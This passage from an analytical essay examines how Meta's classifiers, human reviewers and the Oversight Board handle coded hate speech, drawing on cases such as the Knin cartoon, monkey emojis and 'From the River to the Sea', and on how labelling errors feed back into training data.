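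Reducing both errors requires information that changes how the classifier ranks the posts. For the greeting, that means who is speaking to whom, and for the "cosmopolitan" sentence, it means the word's history and what else the speaker said. A policy can include instructions to consider these things, but it can't supply the identity of the person who wrote the post. Chance and Chang therefore recommend that platforms send such posts to human reviewers. Sending only the posts with middling scores wouldn't be enough, because a classifier that hasn't learned a code will usually give the coded post a confidently low score.

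## How platforms settle disputed readings

A post that a classifier has scored wrongly can be reviewed if somebody reports it. On Facebook and Instagram, a report can pass through software, ordinary reviewers and specialists at Meta, which owns both platforms. Users who disagree with the result can appeal to the Oversight Board, an outside panel that Meta created. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can reject the Board's recommendations. The Board publishes its reasons, so its decisions are a rare public record of how a platform chooses between readings. But because the Board picks cases for the questions they raise, its decisions can't be used to estimate how often Meta makes mistakes.

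### What software does with a report

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025. In Brazil, a Facebook user posted a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and captioned the post with a monkey emoji. In Ireland, an Instagram user condemned teenagers who had shouted a racist slur at a Black woman. Someone replied that they looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with all the monkey emojis.

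Meta's classifier flagged both posts as possible violations. It then rated the Brazilian video harmless and took no action on the Irish comment because it couldn't confidently identify the comment's language as English. Twelve people reported the video and 62 reported the comment, but Meta's system didn't prioritize either post for human review.

Until January 2025, Meta's software could find and remove hateful posts without a report. Since then, Meta has generally waited for a report from a user or a complaint from a Trusted Partner, an outside organisation with its own channel to the company, though it makes exceptions for crises. This approach catches open abuse better than dogwhistles, because the people who understand a dogwhistle often approve of it and most others have no reason to complain.

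Meta also told the Board that large language models now give a second opinion on some decisions, mainly about posts already flagged for removal. This could prevent the removal of a gay man's friendly use of a slur, but it couldn't catch a dogwhistle that nobody had flagged. No language model reviewed either of the monkey posts.

### Forty reviews that agreed

When the people who had reported the two posts appealed, human reviewers left both up. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance and problems with language and software. Meta says it has since fixed the fault that sent the Brazilian video to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. The reviewers' guidance already listed the monkey emoji as a possible racist comparison.

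Language skills made no difference in the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* case. In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper" in which the piper leads rats out of the Croatian city of Knin and into a tractor. The video never names Serbs, but in 1995 Croatian forces retook Knin in an operation that drove out Serb civilians, some of whom fled on tractors. The piper also comes from a village associated with an anti-Serb song. Users reported the video 397 times. Meta's reviewers, all Croatian speakers, assessed it about 40 times and found no violation each time.

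Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each review had even a 10 percent independent chance of finding a violation, all 40 would have missed it only about 1.5 percent of the time. The Board concluded that the reviewers thought the rule covered only explicit comparisons. Meta had told them to apply the letter of the policy and ignore intent, so many may have understood the cartoon and still passed it. In a dataset, their 40 matching labels would look like unusually reliable ground truth.

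### How a post reaches a specialist

Reviewers can escalate a difficult post to Meta's internal specialists, who are allowed to consider intent and give more weight to context. Nobody escalated the Knin cartoon. Meta's policy team examined it only after the Board took up the case, and decided it broke the spirit of the hate speech policy but not the letter. Later, while writing its explanation for the Board, Meta decided the cartoon broke the letter too.

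Escalation can depend on luck. In the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of words used to insult effeminate men. The aim stated in the caption was "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Five reviewers, all fluent in Arabic, looked at the post in turn. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld the removal.

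Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice its removal and asked for an internal review. As the Board pointed out, employees can catch only the mistakes they come across, so this route favours posts in English and posts by groups that are well represented at Meta.

Meta decides in advance which symbols need a specialist. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes three groups of symbols linked to banned organisations and ideologies. Ordinary reviewers can remove symbols in the first two groups, which are either notorious or mostly used by extremists. Only specialists judge the third group, a very short list of symbols that also have common innocent uses. The kolovrat, a kind of swastika that neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use, is in the second group. The Odal rune, a letter from an old European alphabet that the Nazis adopted,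 is in the third.

A pagan who posts a kolovrat is therefore more likely to have the post removed than someone who posts an Odal rune, whatever either of them means by the symbol. Meta told the Board that it updates the second list continuously but had never completed a systematic audit of the first or third.

### Reasonably understood by whom?

The Oversight Board ruled that Meta's hate speech policy already covered implicit references to a group, and that the Knin cartoon violated it. The Board recommended that Meta say so openly and tell reviewers that implicit references are banned when they "would reasonably be understood", but it didn't specify who had to understand them that way.

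The Board took the comments and reports as proof that viewers had understood the cartoon, and said the references were apparent to Serbs and Croatians. It therefore seems to judge meaning by how an ordinary person from the region who knows about the war would read the post. This test works for the tractor, which is widely understood in Croatia, but is much harder to apply to a code that few people know, such as "cosmopolitan".

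Comments and reports are also a biased sample, because people who miss a reference don't write in about it. These responses show that some viewers understood the cartoon, but not what share did.

Meta changed the test when it accepted the recommendation "in part". In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*, Meta promised to remove implicit hate speech if someone escalates it and "we can reasonably understand the user's intent". Under this rule, Meta's own staff decide what the speaker meant. No reviewer had escalated the Knin cartoon, so the rule would have left it up until the Board intervened.

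Meta defended its caution with the example of a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally captioned "wow", which could express admiration or horror. When Meta can't tell which is meant, it leaves the post up. But if a listed slur appears without enough context to show a permitted use, reviewers lean towards treating it as a violation, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*. Meta also removes references to banned ideologies when the user's intention is unclear.

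Meta's rules therefore favour leaving a doubtful post up if any hostility is implicit, and removing it if it contains a listed word or symbol. This is partly reasonable, because a listed slur is more likely to be hostile than an ordinary word. But the rules tend to produce the same two errors as Meta's classifiers, leaving up the "cosmopolitan" sentence and removing the friendly greeting.

### Disagreements within the Board

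The symbols decision covers three Instagram posts. One showed a woman with a kolovrat and the words "Slavic Army" across her face covering. Its caption was about pride in being Slavic. Most of the Oversight Board thought the post glorified white nationalism, pointing to the military language and the hope that the user's "people will wake up". A minority said Slavic pride also has cultural and historical meanings, and would have left the post up, perhaps with less promotion. The user could have explained the post but didn't submit a statement.

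The Board agreed about the other two posts, which both contained the Odal rune. One also showed an iron cross with a swastika, a rifle and the white supremacist slogan "Defend Europe", and the Board upheld its removal. The other offered prints of the rune wrapped around a sword, with a quotation from the German nationalist writer Ernst Jünger and a history of the rune that omitted the Nazis. The Board let it stay because one suspicious sign wasn't enough to justify removing it.

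Simple arithmetic supports looking for several signs. Suppose one in ten posts with the rune is supremacist, and each further sign is four times as common in supremacist posts as in others. One further sign raises the probability to about 31 percent, and three raise it to about 88 percent. The second figure assumes that the signs occur independently, so it is too high when they tend to appear together, as when a slogan and a rifle are printed on the same T-shirt.

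The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024) concerns three Facebook posts from November 2023, soon after Hamas attacked Israel and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza. The phrase refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean. Some people hear it as a call to destroy Israel and drive out or kill its Jews, while others hear it as a call for Palestinian self-determination and equal rights.

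All the Board's members agreed that these three posts should stay up, because they expressed solidarity with Palestinians and didn't call for violence or praise Hamas. They disagreed about what Meta should do with less clear posts. The majority said the phrase has no single meaning and predates Hamas. It opposed removing posts with the phrase by default, or even using the phrase to trigger a review, because that would suppress protected political speech. A minority noted that Hamas had put the phrase in its 2017 charter, and argued that the attacks had changed what it conveys. They wanted Meta to presume that the phrase glorifies Hamas unless the post clearly shows otherwise.

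Knowing how people usually use the phrase would help, but the Board's data couldn't show this. Researchers found 82,082 uses in English on public Facebook pages, groups and accounts in the months after the attacks, compared with 1,400 in the six months before. They found no posts explicitly calling for Jews' deaths or supporting the attacks. However, their data left out posts Meta had already removed, and Meta didn't supply figures for those.

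Better figures might not have settled the matter, because choosing between the two approaches requires a view about which error is worse. The minority's presumption would make Palestinians' supporters show their innocence, while the majority's approach lets a Hamas supporter post the phrase on its own and deny its violent meaning.

### The reader behind each decision

The Board doesn't explicitly choose a reader, but its reasoning can be matched with the five candidates from earlier:

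| Case | Closest candidate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knin cartoon | Ordinary reader who knows the region's history | Comments, reports and the history of the war |
| Arabic slurs | Speaker | The caption's stated purpose |
| Kolovrat and Odal rune | Expert judging the speaker's intention | Other symbols and slogans in the post |
| "From the River to the Sea", majority | Ordinary reader of the whole post | Signs of solidarity and no call for violence |
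| "From the River to the Sea", minority | Target group and code's audience | Hamas's charter and the October attacks |
| Monkey emojis | Ordinary reader who knows the context | Racism in football and the video above the comment |

The speaker's intention comes up in nearly every case, but the Board has to infer it from the post and its context. In practice, the Board asks what an informed reader would think the speaker meant, much as English courts do in innuendo cases.

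The target group rarely has the final say. In the "River to the Sea" decision, the Oversight Board acknowledged that the phrase may frighten Jewish listeners, but repeated its view that companies shouldn't restrict speech solely to protect people from offence. Under Australia's section 18C, by contrast, offence to a reasonable member of the group counts.

A symbol's most common use does not settle how a particular post should be read. For the monkey-emoji cases, the Oversight Board looked at the 150 most popular public posts using the emoji on Facebook and Instagram. Most showed actual monkeys, jokes or pranks. Among the posts discussing Black people, some were racist, some condemned racism, and others seemed to be by Black users joking about themselves, though the Board said it couldn't verify who those users were.

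### Who tells Meta about codes

Outside groups can correct some of this ignorance. Trusted Partners report posts that Meta's own systems miss, and Meta asks civil society organisations which words belong on its slur lists. The Board invites public comments on its full cases, commissions research and meets experts and advocacy groups.

The Oversight Board is now consulting in the same way about AI. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on October 1, announces research into how companies can moderate with large language models while protecting free expression and reducing harm. CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, replied that coded language can look harmless without enough context. It gave the example of an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" and a juice-box emoji.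 The example documents the code, but a post with only the emoji would be a harder test for a moderation model, because Hitler's presence makes the hostility obvious even to a reader who has never seen the emoji used this way.

Critics can object that this gives organised groups more influence than unorganised ones. The symbols cases involved posts linked to Serbia, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Germany, yet 95 of the 100 public comments came from the United States and Canada and only one from Europe. The monkey-emoji cases drew nine comments, none from Europe or Latin America.

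Reporting channels are unequal too. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025) describes a special channel through which clubs, managers or federations can report abuse on behalf of athletes enrolled as Meta's partners. A Real Madrid player may have all three to report for him. The woman whom the Irish teenagers abused in the street presumably had none, and 62 people reported the comment about people like her without success.

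Organising may also be dangerous. The Oversight Board wants Meta to ask minorities in each country about slurs, but some countries punish LGBTQ+ people for expressing themselves, so the people who know the most about these slurs may not be able to form a public group. User reports don't solve this, because hostile groups can organise to file them too. The user behind the Arabic post said homophobic trolls had mass-reported the account.

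The objection is weaker when a group supplies facts. If CyberWell says that antisemites use a juice box to mean Jews, Meta can check this against posts, so CyberWell's size doesn't matter. But a group's size shouldn't give extra weight to its judgement that Meta should ban a phrase. The "River to the Sea" cases drew 2,412 comments, with organisations on both sides. The Anti-Defamation League and the American Jewish Committee stressed the phrase's violent uses, while Jewish Voice for Peace was among the groups linking it to Palestinian rights.

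### What Meta agreed to change

Meta has to answer the Board's recommendations publicly, but it doesn't have to follow them. Its answers in these cases were mixed:

| Recommendation | Meta's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban implicit references that people would reasonably understand | In part | Its rules now mention "ambiguous or implicit language", but Meta has to be able to understand it |
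| Translate reviewers' guidance into Arabic | Refused | Guidance stays in English |
| Explain how it makes, enforces and audits slur lists | Agreed | Published an overview |
| Define "references" to banned groups in its public rules | In full | Promised for a later update |
| Audit symbols, explain the lists and flag sudden rises in wrongful removals | Assessing feasibility | Pointed to an existing system for flagging errors, with no firm new commitment by August 2025 |
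| Audit training data for hateful emojis | In full | Described its existing daily updates |
| Coordinate its rules against hate campaigns | Already does this | No further updates planned |
| Monitor hateful emojis during the World Cup | In full | Promised monitoring and a later report |

The phrase "in full" can mean less than it seems to. The Board had asked Meta for detailed results from a first audit of the training data. Meta replied that the data already included emojis in many languages, and that it would consider how to share "relevant insights" with the Board in confidence. Outsiders wouldn't be able to check anything shared that way.

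On the World Cup's opening day, Board member Julie Owono (2026), in *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins*, praised Meta for accepting two of the three emoji recommendations but said its answer on hate campaigns fell short. The remaining gap affects people whom campaigns target without naming. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had responded to by the end of 2025, though these responses can include refusals.

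The overview of slur lists made Meta's process more open. Meta says its regional teams collect at least 50 examples of a word before adding it, and review each list once a year. Mistakes continued, however. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* describes a Brazilian carousel from September 2025 that celebrated older lesbian couples. Meta removed one image from the carousel, although the slur "sapatão" appeared only in two others and the user was reclaiming the word. Meta restored the image after the Board raised the case.

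The Board has seen the same error in at least three other cases. In September 2024 it asked Meta to publish comparable figures on how accurately it enforces its hate speech rules across languages and regions. Meta agreed to share some of this data with the Board confidentially, then postponed the assessment, and the Board was still waiting when it decided the Brazilian case.

### How a mistake comes back

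A reviewer's mistake can also affect posts the reviewer never sees. Meta trains its classifiers on reports that people have reviewed, and generally updates the training data daily. Suppose users report 1,000 comments that use the monkey emoji as the Irish one did, and reviewers recognise 30 percent of them as racist. The training data would contain 300 "harmful" labels and 700 "harmless" ones, and a classifier that learned them perfectly would score the next such comment at about 0.3. If the Board corrected two of the labels, the score would barely change. Meta hasn't disclosed whether the two monkey posts entered its training data.

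Matching databases spread mistakes more directly. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes "banks" of images and videos that the company has already judged, which its software uses to find matching content. If a reviewer wrongly adds a pagan's kolovrat as a violation, the software can remove matching images without anyone considering who posted them or why. The banks also contain material Meta has judged harmless, so a coded image that reviewers misunderstood could be stored as safe.

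Meta has a system that detects when a banked item is matching more and more harmless content, so that staff can check whether the item should stay in the bank. This should catch a harmless image that many people share. But someone has to recognise the matches as harmless first, and reviewers won't do that if they all misunderstand the image in the same way.

Earlier decisions can also prevent a better-informed person from being heard. After enough reviewers had approved the Knin cartoon, Meta's software began closing new reports of it automatically. One of these reports came from a user who was apparently in Serbia. The user later explained to the Oversight Board that the piper stood for the Croatian army and the rats for expelled Serbs, but this explanation had no effect until the Board took the case.

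Language models are another source of labels. Meta said in April 2026 that "advanced AI" would help enforce its rules, partly because it adapts better to new code words and emoji meanings. Meta also said that classifiers would train on samples of the posts the AI had acted on. The classifiers could learn codes that human reviewers miss, but they could also learn to repeat the AI's false alarms. If the samples include only posts the AI acted on, the classifiers won't learn the codes it missed.

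*Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, from the Oversight Board, calls for regular audits of how such models perform, with people involved in retraining them. Those people will need to know why earlier reviewers decided as they did. When the Board asked why reviewers had removed the Arabic post, Meta couldn't explain, because it doesn't require reviewers to record their reasons. A short note with each decision would show whether a reviewer had missed a code or had understood it and thought the rules allowed it. Meta could then correct the labels where reviewers had missed a code before training on them, and clarify the rules where reviewers had understood the code but thought it was allowed.
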